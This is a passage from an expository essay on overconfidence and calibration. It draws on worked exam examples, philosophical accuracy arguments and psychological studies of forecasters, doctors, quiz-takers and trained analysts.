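Iris makes the opposite mistake on easy questions. She stakes 20 percent where Nora stakes 80 percent, so after nine wins and one loss Iris has about $4,100 and Nora has about $39,700.

Excessive doubt does less harm when a reasoner can easily check its answers. Suppose the examiner will reveal the correct answer to any question in exchange for half a point. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth 4 points, so anyone less than 87.5 percent sure of an answer gains on average by checking it. Nora checks her answers to the hard questions and raises her score to 55. Victor is 95 percent sure of every answer, so he checks none, leaves his mistakes in place and still scores 0. Iris checks all 100 answers and scores 50, so her doubts now lose her only 5 points compared with Nora.

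Victor's overconfidence also leads him to reject good advice. Suppose each hard question has two possible answers, and a friend gets 80 percent of these questions right, making mistakes independently of Victor's. When they disagree, the friend is right about 73 percent of the time. Victor overrates himself but judges his friend correctly, so he calculates that he is right in about 83 percent of their disagreements. He keeps his own answers and gets 60 percent right, when he could have gotten 80 percent by copying his friend's.

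### Why Victor expects to do well

Victor could make all these decisions logically without noticing anything wrong, because his calculations start from his own confidence. A well-known philosophical argument about accuracy shows that this problem is general.

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, proposed that a rational person should aim for credences that are as accurate as possible. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. Nobody can choose the most accurate credences without knowing which claims are true, so Joyce proposed that a person should hold credences that "in her best judgment" are likely to be at least as accurate overall as any alternative.

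Under a proper scoring rule, every coherent reasoner already meets this standard. A reasoner is coherent if her credences obey the laws of probability. For example, her credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1. The calculation that shows honest reporting is the best policy under the Brier score also applies to choosing what to believe, so she expects any other credence to be less accurate than the one she has.

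In one of Joyce's examples, an incoherent reasoner gives a claim a credence of 0.6 and its denial 0.2, although the two should add up to 1. Her penalty in dollars is the average of the two squared errors, so she loses 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost her 9 cents or 49 cents, a penny less either way. Joyce proved that, given certain conditions on how to measure accuracy, for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is a set that obeys them and is more accurate however the world turns out.

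The conditions are controversial. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher objected that two of them are implausible and that the proof fails without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers who make such arguments now most commonly assume a strictly proper scoring rule.

Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration. Victor is coherent if he gives each of his answers a credence of 0.95 and its denial 0.05. On a hard question, he expects a Brier loss of about 0.05 from his 0.95 and 0.17 from a credence of 0.6. The actual average losses on hard questions are 0.36 for 0.95 and 0.24 for 0.6. He would still reject Nora's 0.6 if she offered it, because he would expect it to be less accurate.

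A coherent reasoner also expects to be calibrated. Victor's credences commit him to expecting 95 right answers out of 100, just as Nora's commit her to expecting 75. The accuracy argument therefore gives both of them a reason to report their credences honestly and keep them consistent, but it gives Victor no reason to think his are too high. Joyce did not intend it to. He rejected earlier attempts by the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony to base a similar argument on calibration, because he did not consider calibration a reasonable measure of accuracy. The forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning illustrates the problem.

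Victor can learn that he is overconfident only from evidence about his own record. If he found out that 30 of his last 50 hard answers were right, and expected the next ones to be similar, he would lower his confidence to around 60 percent, which he would then expect to be the most accurate figure. Psychologists can test whether people like Victor respond to their records this way.

### How people respond to error and its costs

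The psychologists Albert Mannes and Don Moore looked for overconfidence in what people did, instead of asking them how sure they were. Their method relies on mistakes in one direction often being worse than mistakes in the other. Arriving at the airport early is a nuisance, but arriving late may mean missing the flight, so travelers should allow extra time, and allow more when they are less sure how long the journey will take.

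Suppose a trip takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of ten minutes, and a traveler is willing to miss one flight in 20. If the times follow a bell curve, she needs to allow about 16 extra minutes. If she thinks her estimate is more precise than it is, with a standard deviation of five minutes, she will allow only 8 extra minutes and miss about one flight in five.

In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013), Mannes and Moore asked people to estimate the temperature in their own city on various past dates, and rewarded good estimates with lottery tickets. In one condition, an estimate earned tickets if it was correct or missed by up to a set margin in either direction. In a second, it could be too high by that margin but not too low, and in a third, too low but not too high. The first condition measured how much participants knew, and the other two measured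 how much they allowed for error.

Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough. Mannes and Moore, quoted in Curry's *I know I'm right* (2013), write that larger adjustments would have earned participants significantly more, given what they knew. *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the more confident people were in their estimates, the less they adjusted them in response to feedback and to the cost of being wrong.

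Participants who adjusted too little also tended to give 90 percent ranges that were too narrow and to express more confidence in their knowledge of local temperatures. Mannes and Moore used this to argue against another explanation, that participants stuck close to their best guess however sure of it they were.

Feedback helped less than one might hope. Participants who received none were the most confident and the most overprecise, but those who learned their true errors still adjusted too little. Mannes and Moore eliminated the bias only by giving a third group false feedback that made their errors look 2.5 times as large as they were. Simply showing Victor his results may therefore not be enough to make him calibrated. (The same account points out that weather forecasters, who get regular feedback on their forecasts, are well calibrated.)

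### Confidence apart from knowledge

The effects of confidence are hard to isolate because confident people sometimes do know more. In *Thinking without knowing*, Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023) tried to change students' confidence without changing their knowledge. After testing the students on blackjack strategy, they showed some of them a graph comparing their confidence with how often they had been right, along with advice that for most of them meant being less confident. They showed others the odds of various results from drawing another card, which looked helpful but were hard to use.

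Average confidence fell from 78 to 72 percent in the first group and rose from 78 to 79 percent in the second, while neither group's knowledge changed significantly. When the students later played blackjack on a computer, the more confident group bet an average of $67 a hand and the less confident group $57. The more confident group also used a screen of hints less. The hints would probably have helped them, since students who looked at them more often played better.

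These results support the argument, but not strongly. The differences in betting and in the use of hints were statistically significant only in one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. Almost all of the difference in confidence came from the graph of past mistakes. Seeing such a graph may also make people more cautious in other ways, so the researchers may have changed more than confidence. They also had too little data to tell whether confidence affected the students' winnings.

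In a larger, correlational study in September 2021, researchers asked 997 people with at least some interest in college football to pick the winners of 40 games and state how sure they were of each pick. About half judged games from the previous season, and the rest predicted upcoming ones. Their average confidence was 72 percent, but they were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

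In each of 16 rounds, participants then guessed which of two teams would rank higher at the end of the season and bet between 10 cents and a dollar of play money on the guess. In the first eight rounds, they saw the teams' previous ratings for free and could change their guesses. In the last eight, they had to pay 10 cents to see the ratings. The researchers measured how each kind of behavior related to confidence after adjusting for how many games people had picked correctly.

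| | Correlation with confidence |
|---|---|
| Size of bets | 0.18 |
| Paying for information | 0.10 |
| Changing guesses after seeing information | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Feeling open to information | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Feeling decisive | 0.20 |
| Feeling empowered | 0.25 |

More confident people placed bigger bets, as the argument predicts. But contrary to the argument, they were also slightly more likely to pay for information, though this link was clear only among those who had judged past games. Among those who had predicted future games, more confident people made slightly less use of the free ratings. Confidence was unrelated to how open people said they would feel to new information, and those who said they would feel more open bought less of it.

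All of these relationships are weak. Confidence and the three feelings together explained about 4 percent of the differences in betting and less than 2 percent of the differences in buying information. Adjusting for knowledge did very little, because nearly everyone was close to guessing and the scores were too unreliable to separate people who knew more from those who knew less. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so something else may explain the results. For instance, fans who want to seem knowledgeable might both claim to be sure and buy more information.

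The two studies support the claim about stakes better than the claim about checking. Stone and colleagues cite several other studies in which confident people looked for less information or took less advice. Home buyers who thought they knew more were less likely to use an educational website about mortgages, and overconfident students worked through fewer practice problems. But Stone and colleagues also cite studies that found the reverse, particularly when people were confident in their ability to use information well. Someone who is sure of an answer may see no need to check it, but someone who feels expert may enjoy looking further. Victor's confidence implies that he should refuse to buy answers, but real people with his confidence do not always behave that way.

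Confidence can still help people judge how reliable their answers are. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. Confidence in a specific judgment was associated with greater accuracy, but confidence in one's abilities in general was associated with lower accuracy. People therefore have some reason to rely more on their judgment of headlines they feel surer about, but believing they are good at spotting false news is no reason to skip checking.

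### When overconfidence pays

If overconfidence leads to bad decisions, it is puzzling that so many people are overconfident. Some researchers think it must bring benefits that outweigh the mistakes, at least for the overconfident person.

*The evolution of overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) models this as a contest over a resource. If only one individual claims the resource, it gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is, and each claims the resource if it believes it is stronger. Overconfident individuals claim more often and sometimes win unopposed, while less confident ones avoid many fights they would have won. In this model, overconfidence is the best strategy when the resource's value is at least twice the harm from fighting over it.

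The advantage of overconfidence depends partly on how individuals decide whether to claim a prize. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a fight costs 2, and an individual has a 40 percent chance of winning. Fighting then gains it 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 on average, even if the rival never backs down. A calibrated individual that fights only when it is probably stronger will stay out, while an overconfident one that mistakes its 40 percent chance for 60 percent will fight. But a calibrated individual that compared the prize with the cost would fight whenever its chance was above 20 percent. It would gain just as much from this contest, and would still stay out of fights in which its chance was only 10 percent.

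Johnson (2013) explains that engineers deliberately make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast, because missing a real fire would be much worse. The homeowner can still know that most alarms are false. When one kind of mistake is worse than another, a person can act on a lower probability without overestimating it. If they inflate the belief instead, they will carry it into other decisions where the consequences are different. Even so, a fixed bias may be easier to evolve than the ability to weigh consequences and probabilities in every new situation, so this objection does not refute Johnson and Fowler's explanation of where overconfidence came from.

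The persuasive benefit of overconfidence is harder to explain away, because it can depend on the belief itself. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves to deceive others, since a sincere believer doesn't show a conscious bluffer's nervousness. Darwinian Business' *The evolutionary logic of overconfidence* (2019) describes experiments with 688 German students, some of whom tried to convince "employers" that they had done well on an intelligence test. The employers gave higher ratings to students who had received an encouraging but unreliable hint about their performance, even after the researchers adjusted for their actual scores.

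One problem with Trivers's idea is that listeners should learn to discount confident claims if so many of them are exaggerated. Dawson and de Meza (2026) argue in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* that overconfidence remains informative because it leads to mistakes, and able people make fewer or less damaging ones when they overrate themselves. They can therefore sustain more self-belief than others can, much as only a healthy peacock can carry a large tail. Listeners do discount what they hear, so they underestimate anyone who is not overconfident. In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, de Meza says that "people talk confidently but act cautiously." On this account, people have a hidden safeguard in loss aversion, the tendency to fear losses more than they value equal gains.

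This theory supports part of the argument it seems to threaten, because overconfidence can work as a signal only if it harms the overconfident person by causing bad decisions. But if people are both overconfident and too afraid of losses, the two biases may partly cancel out, and someone who corrects only the overconfidence could end up too timid. Dawson and de Meza conclude that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave poor advice when he urged people to get rid of both. Nora's success on the exam depends on her weighing gains and losses correctly as well as having the right credences.

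Overconfidence may also help people persist. A founder might give her new company a 50 percent chance of success when only 10 percent of similar companies succeed. Her mistake may keep her working through setbacks that would have made a calibrated person quit, and if the company does well, she and its customers benefit. Even a 10 percent chance may be worth taking if the reward is large enough, but a founder who knew the real odds might be too discouraged to try.

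Overconfidence can benefit people, but it does not make them more reliable. An employer who hires a student because of her inflated self-belief gets a less able worker than he expects. If a founder puts her company's chance of success at 50% when it is really 10%, an investor who believes her and backs ten such companies will expect five to succeed, but on average only one will.

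## How well calibrated people are

Most people who take calibration tests are more like Victor than Nora, though few miss by as much as his 20 points. The size of the error depends heavily on the kind of question and its difficulty.

### General-knowledge questions

Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues in Oregon ran the best-known tests of calibration, starting in 1977. Participants chose between two answers to a question, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and then rated their confidence from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty.

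*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives typical results. People were right about 60 percent of the time when they were 70 percent confident, and about 75 percent of the time when they were 90 percent confident. In experiments that Fischhoff and Lichtenstein ran with Paul Slovic, participants were wrong about 20 percent of the time when they were completely certain, yet they were confident enough in these answers to bet money on them. With a 20 percent error rate, a bet that risks more than $4 to win $1 loses money on average.

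People in these tests were right more often when they were more confident, but their accuracy rose more slowly than their confidence. As confidence rose from 70 to 100 percent, accuracy rose by only about 20 percentage points.

Koriat and colleagues found a gap of the usual size between confidence and accuracy. In their first experiment, 68 volunteers recruited through a student newspaper ad were 72 percent confident on average and right 63 percent of the time. Three more groups of volunteers, who answered questions from the same pool, had gaps of 7 to 10 points.

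In a later survey of the general public by BIT, a behavioral science consultancy, people who said they were 100 percent sure were wrong 15 percent of the time. About one respondent in five had an average confidence within 5 percentage points of their accuracy, and overconfident people outnumbered underconfident ones by almost five to one. A 2025 BIT report cites new studies with representative samples from Western and non-Western countries, in which 80 to 90 percent of people were overconfident about general knowledge. BIT says its own behavioral scientists don't always pass its calibration tests.

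### Ranges that are too narrow

People do much worse when they give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true figure. Moore and Healy cite earlier studies in which such ranges contained it only 30 to 50 percent of the time. If people's errors follow a bell curve, ranges that are right half the time would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to be right 90 percent of the time, and ranges that are right 30 percent of the time would have to be more than four times as wide.

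Moore and Healy got better results with a different method. They gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes. Each student divided 100 percent among the possible scores, from zero to ten, instead of giving a range. They did this both for their own score and for that of another random participant. Part of their pay depended on a proper scoring rule, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

Moore and Healy used each set of answers to work out the range of scores that the student gave a total probability of about 90 percent. These ranges contained the real score 73 percent of the time. The hit rate was 55 percent for predictions students made before seeing the quiz and 86 percent for estimates they made just after taking it. The earlier studies mostly asked people about quantities they knew little about, which may be one reason their hit rates were so low.

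The students also had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong. Those whose estimates of their own scores were furthest off tended to give the widest ranges (the correlation between width and error was 0.54), but these ranges were still too narrow.

### Hard and easy questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75 percent right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

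The largest collection of evidence comes from *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), which gathered 130 sets of results from two-answer tests of general knowledge. In 95 of these, researchers had picked the questions themselves or had not explained how they chose them. In the other 35, they had drawn the questions at random from a defined group. For example, they might take random pairs from a list of all the world's countries and ask which of the two has more people.

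| | Picked questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | +9 points | +1 point |
| Expected overconfidence if 50% are right | +20 points | +12 points |
| Expected overconfidence if 100% are right | −17 points | −14 points |

The last two rows come from straight lines that Juslin and colleagues fitted to the results. Both lines slope the same way, so the hard-easy effect appears however researchers choose the questions. Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the effect comes from measurement error and the limits of the confidence scale rather than from biased thinking.

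People were exactly as confident about the picked questions as about the random ones, but got fewer of them right. The picked questions were harder, which explains part of the difference in overconfidence. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets, where people got 65 percent of both kinds right, overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the picked questions and 5 on the random ones.

No single figure describes how overconfident people are about general knowledge. BIT cites a review of several hundred studies of various kinds that put the average gap between confidence and accuracy at 15 points. Juslin and colleagues found a gap of either 9 points or 1 point, depending on where the questions came from. The share of people who count as overconfident in a survey must also depend on how hard its questions are, so the figure of 80 to 90 percent describes how the public did on those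 particular tests.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision on the same task

Moore and Healy designed their 18 quizzes to measure all three forms of overconfidence at once. The quizzes covered six subjects, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, students estimated their own score and another participant's.

| Quiz | Real score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
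|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Overplacement here is how much students overestimated their score relative to the other participant's. On hard quizzes, students thought they had gotten about twice as many answers right as they had, but they underrated themselves compared with other people. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores but overrated themselves compared with others. Moore and Healy think this happens because people know even less about others' scores than about their own, so they guess that others did about as well as people usually do.

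Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement were negatively correlated (−0.64), so quizzes that produced more of one tended to produce less of the other. Within any one quiz the correlation was positive (0.29), since a student who overrates her score tends to overrate her rank too. Students were overprecise on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike, giving ranges that were too narrow.

The reversal also appeared in a very different task. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, showed people photographs of ten strangers and asked them to guess each one's weight. Participants given the easy version earned a point for each guess within 40 pounds, while those given the hard version had to come within 3 pounds. Those with the hard version overestimated their scores by 1.3 points and underplaced themselves by 0.3, while those with the easy version underestimated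 their scores by 1.9 points and overplaced themselves by 0.4.

### Weather forecasters and doctors

Weather forecasters were not well calibrated in the records that Brier published in 1950, but by the 1970s they were much better. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) described American programs in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for each day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities, which in meteorology means well-calibrated ones. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips from the same decade, also found weather forecasters well calibrated, but people in most other studies were overconfident.

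When American weather forecasters gave an 80 percent chance of rain, it rained 80 percent of the time. BIT contrasts them with nine doctors who judged whether patients had pneumonia. In a study of more than 1,500 diagnoses, the doctors were right only about 20 percent of the time when they were 80 percent sure.

BIT attributes the difference to feedback. A forecaster makes thousands of predictions and often learns within hours whether each was right, but a doctor may wait much longer to find out. The comparison can't prove this explanation, because the two jobs differ in other ways. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering a needless X-ray, so doctors may overestimate the probability of pneumonia to avoid missing cases.

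Other professions make the explanation more plausible. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, and they too get regular feedback. The bridge players were nearly perfectly calibrated in judgments about bridge, but they may not be as well calibrated on other subjects.

*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* analyzed National Weather Service rain forecasts and found them relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution and discrimination.

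### Political forecasters

Political forecasters often wait months to learn whether they were right, and they rarely face the same question twice. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting experts' predictions about world affairs. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts were overconfident as a group and that simple statistical rules beat most of them. Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

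The project called its best performers "superforecasters". BIT reports that they were almost perfectly calibrated over two years, and that events they gave a 68 percent chance happened more often than events they gave a 63 percent chance. This is the clearest evidence that people can be calibrated about questions that don't repeat. But the group was small and highly selected, and the project put superforecasters in teams with one another, so their record doesn't show what each could have done alone.

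In Don Moore and colleagues' study of the tournament, an hour of training halved ordinary participants' overconfidence, and the effect lasted into the following year. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several judgments, use simple models where they could, and watch for common biases.

Calibration alone is unlikely to explain a large lead in such a tournament. Suppose an ordinary forecaster is overconfident by 15 points at every level of confidence. By Murphy's decomposition, this adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to their Brier score, and training that halved the overconfidence would remove about 0.017 of that. By comparison, A's constant answer of 50 percent scored 0.25. If a superforecaster beats this ordinary forecaster by much more than 0.02, most of the lead must come from discrimination.

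Superforecasters' fine distinctions, such as between 63 and 68 percent, show how carefully they use numbers, but their lead in tournaments comes mostly from larger distinctions. If a forecaster correctly split events she had rated at 65.5 percent into equal groups at 63 and 68 percent, her Brier score would improve by only 0.0006. Splitting them correctly into groups at 41 and 90 percent would improve it by 0.06, about a hundred times as much.

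BIT compares calibration to good form in weightlifting, which anyone can learn, and forecasting skill to lifting heavy weights, which most people will never do. The short course supports the claim that calibration can be learned, at least by people who volunteer to forecast.

### Training with feedback

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried to teach calibration directly. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each and received feedback on their calibration after every session. Koriat and colleagues report that, for 12 of the participants, average overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 and calibration error from 0.015 to 0.005. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

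The gains carried over poorly to other tasks. The trained participants did modestly better on several related tasks but no better on two others. About a third of them had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, so they had little to learn.

Koriat and colleagues suggest that the speed of the improvement is a clue to what people learned. Participants may simply have begun to report lower numbers after seeing their results once, much as the bystander corrected C's forecasts without knowing anything about the subject. This would help explain why the training didn't transfer well. Someone who learns to say 80 percent whenever she feels 90 percent sure would be better calibrated on questions as hard as those she practiced on, but worse calibrated on easy questions, where people are often underconfident.

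In a 2024 study that BIT describes, calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts with estimates, but on some tasks it made underconfident analysts even more underconfident. A trainer therefore needs to know which way a person errs, and on what kind of question, before advising them to be less sure.

Repeated feedback doesn't always help, even on the same task. Moore and Healy told students their scores after every quiz. Over the 18 quizzes, the amount by which students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 questions to 0.63, but the trend was not statistically significant. The quizzes varied in subject and difficulty and came in a largely random order, so a correction that suited one quiz might not suit the next.

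Besides feedback, teaching people learning strategies can improve their calibration. BIT cites a 2022 review of 56 studies in which such teaching improved calibration by about 0.57 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The best methods had learners predict their results, compare the predictions with what happened, and explain the material to themselves.

### Listing reasons against an answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people become overconfident because they think mainly of evidence for the answer they prefer. If so, making them look for evidence against that answer should reduce their overconfidence, even without feedback.

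In the first experiment, 68 volunteers answered one set of ten questions in the ordinary way. For a second set, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, as confidence fell by about 2 points and accuracy rose by 4.

The average Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. A little under half of the improvement came from better calibration. The rest came because people got more answers right and were better at telling likely answers from unlikely ones. Writing out reasons apparently made people think harder about the questions as well as their confidence.

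The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Another 200 volunteers answered 30 questions normally, then 30 more with written reasons. After choosing each of these later answers, one group wrote a reason for it, one wrote a reason against it, and one wrote a reason of each kind.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons | Calibration error without reasons | Calibration error with reasons |
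|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Writing a reason in favor made almost no difference, which fits the idea that people do this anyway. Writing a reason against helped, but much less than the full list had in the first experiment. The fall in calibration error in the "one against" group was the only statistically significant change in the table. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written mostly reasons in favor. If those were the people most attached to their own answers, leaving them out may have made the method look better than it is.

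Changing how people report their confidence seems to help even less. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) tested a procedure that put less emphasis on numbers and made people compare how much they knew about different questions. Apart from a few small improvements, people did no better than with the usual method.

### Age and experience

Prims and Moore ran five studies to test whether people become better calibrated as they get older and learn from their mistakes. In the first, 183 people aged 19 to 78 guessed weights from photographs and then estimated how well they and another participant had done. Older people were no better at guessing weights. They were no more or less likely to overestimate their own scores or how well they had done compared with the other participant, but they made more precise estimates of the other participant's score. The correlation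 between age and precision was 0.16, so age accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in precision.

Prims and Moore repeated the study four times and concluded that experience may make people surer without making them better calibrated. The pattern was strongest when people divided probability among possible scores. It did not appear when they gave ranges, so it may depend on how people are asked to state their confidence. Because the studies compared people of different ages at one time, they can't show that anyone became more certain with age.

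The older people's extra precision may not have been a mistake. In the first study, participants on average spread their estimates of other people's scores too widely, with a variance of about 3, compared with a little over 1 for the real scores. Narrower estimates could therefore have been closer to the truth.

Experience at a job can increase confidence without improving judgment if the job gives poor feedback. Prims and Moore cite research in which police officers grew more confident over the years that they could spot a liar. An officer may have to wait years for a trial to end, and even the verdict is weak evidence about whether a suspect lied in a particular interview. BIT cites a 2023 review that found experts in several fields overconfident in their answers, especially when researchers had identified them by credentials or job titles instead of testing their knowledge.

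## Whether poor calibration shows irrationality

In most calibration tests, people are right less often than their confidence implies. Many psychologists have concluded that people are irrational, meaning they believe things more firmly than their evidence warrants. But the nurse with the faulty thermometer was reasonable even though she was wrong every time, so the conclusion needs a further argument. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst worked out what that argument would have to be and found that it holds in simple cases but often fails in real tests.

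### Actual confidence, rational confidence and truth

Dorst showed 200 US residents random pairs of the country's 20 largest cities, such as Denver and Phoenix. For each pair, they picked the city they thought had more people and said how sure they were, from 50 to 100 percent. Dorst then sorted the questions by how many of the answers were right.

| Questions | Average confidence | Share right |
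|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Easy (more than 75% of answers right) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard (less than 75% of answers right) | 75.1% | 45.2% |

On the hard questions, people were 75 percent confident but only 45 percent right, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. (Phoenix is larger than Denver, and San Jose is larger than Seattle.)

Dorst distinguishes three quantities that matter here. Take all the answers that someone gives with 80 percent confidence. Her actual confidence in them, *C*, is 0.8. The share of them that are true, *T*, might be 0.6. Her rational confidence, *R*, is the average confidence that her evidence made reasonable. She is overconfident if *T* is below *C*, and irrationally overconfident if *R* is below *C*. (Dorst's own terms are "over-calibrated" for the first and "overconfident" for the second.)

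Experiments measure *C* and *T*, but nobody observes *R*. Dorst found no calibration study that included *R* as a variable. Researchers have assumed that *T* is a good guide to it. Anyone who accuses people of being too confident for their evidence also assumes that *R* exists, though a skeptic might doubt that it does.

### Rational credences that are sure to be miscalibrated

It is easy to invent cases in which *T* and *R* differ. In one of Dorst's examples, Georgie is wrong about most of her geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook, but she may have used her evidence perfectly well.

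In another example, an urn holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed coins. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. A player who knows this should be 60 percent confident, for each toss, that it will land heads. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so either all the claims she holds at 60 percent will be true or none will. She can be certain in advance that her rational credences will be miscalibrated.

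Dorst admits that such cases are contrived. Still, ordinary quizzes can resemble the urn when one mistaken idea affects many answers. Someone who wrongly believes that the most famous American cities are always the largest will get many questions about city size wrong for the same reason.

### What a coherent forecaster must expect

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day and learns what happened before making the next forecast. An examiner selects some of the days for a test, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knew when making the forecast, such as "every day with a forecast close to 30 percent". Dawid proved that if the selection goes on forever, a coherent forecaster must be certain that the share of selected days with rain will converge on his average forecast for those days, but this does not guarantee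 that it will.

Each forecast is the forecaster's best estimate given everything he knows at the time. He therefore expects each error to be zero on average, whatever has happened so far. Since he sees no tendency for the errors to build up in one direction, he expects their average to approach zero over a long enough run.

But other people need not share the forecaster's certainty. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. This person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but will probably be wrong within days. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecaster, some possible pattern of weather would make the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it might rain on only 20 percent of the days when the forecast was 80 percent. The theorem therefore gives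 an examiner no reason to expect a coherent forecaster to be calibrated.

Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for the theory that rationality is coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated. He also cannot adjust his forecasts after a long run of errors, because they already took his record into account. Dawid thought a sensible forecaster would adjust them anyway, and so would have to be incoherent. Kadane was less troubled, partly because no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict a prediction about an infinite run.

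Most people who take quizzes, by contrast, don't learn the answers as they go. Victor can treat his results as new evidence and lower his confidence without being incoherent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, explain that a coherent person who learns every outcome always expects to be calibrated, but one who doesn't expects it only under a further condition. In the urn example, a player who sees the first toss will switch to 100 or 0 percent for the other nine and be right every time.

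### When a poor record is evidence of irrationality

Dorst's own link between being rational and being right depends on deference, which means adopting the credences of someone better informed. Suppose Bianca claims she can tell from the markings on antique coins how strongly each is biased toward heads or tails. Nobody else can read the markings, but old records show how the coins landed. An examiner shows her the markings on many randomly chosen coins, and she guesses how each landed and says how sure she is.

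If about 80 percent of the guesses she makes with 80 percent confidence are right, the examiner has evidence that she can read the markings, since she would get this result if she could, and it would otherwise be a coincidence. If only 60 percent are right, she is probably overestimating the biases.

In an ordinary quiz, rational confidence plays the part of the coin's bias. The same reasoning works if two conditions hold for the answers that a test-taker gives with 80 percent confidence. Dorst calls the first Deference:

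P(an answer is right | *R* = *x*) = *x*

In other words, if the examiner learned that the test-taker's evidence supported an average confidence of 70 percent in these answers, the examiner would also be 70 percent confident in each. This is reasonable if the test-taker knows everything the examiner does about the test, and more about what bears on each answer. The second condition, Independence, is that once the examiner knows *R*, learning whether some answers are right doesn't change the examiner's confidence in the others. If both conditions hold, *T* will probably be close to *R*, for the same reason that a coin's share of heads over many tosses is usually close to its bias.

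Dorst gives an example in which a person answers 50 questions with 80 percent confidence in each answer. An examiner first treats every whole percentage from 60 to 99 as equally likely to be the rational confidence, so there is a 37.5 percent chance that it is below 75. When the examiner learns that only 35 of the 50 answers were right, that chance rises to 78 percent. The poor score is therefore good evidence of irrational overconfidence.

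Suppose the examiner also knows that the questions were trickier than the test-taker could have realized, so that answers deserving 80 percent confidence were right only 70 percent of the time. A rational person would then get 35 out of 50 right on average. The same score now lowers the chance that rational confidence was below 75 percent, from 37.5 to 22 percent.

These conditions explain the earlier cases. Deference fails for Georgie because the examiner knows that her textbook was out of date and she does not. Independence fails for the urn because one toss reveals how all the others land.

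Deference is controversial. Some philosophers think two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If so, an examiner might have no reason to adopt the test-taker's rational credence. Dorst leaves open whether people who hold this view can justify inferring irrationality from poor calibration, even in simple cases.

### Tricky questions

Psychologists had already argued that tricky questions made people look worse calibrated than they were. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued that people who don't know an answer rely on a cue that has worked in the past. For example, a German asked which of two cities is larger may remember that only one has a soccer team in the top league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, the city with the team was larger in 91 percent of such pairs. Someone who has learned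 this from experience will choose that city, be about 90 percent sure, and be well calibrated on random pairs.

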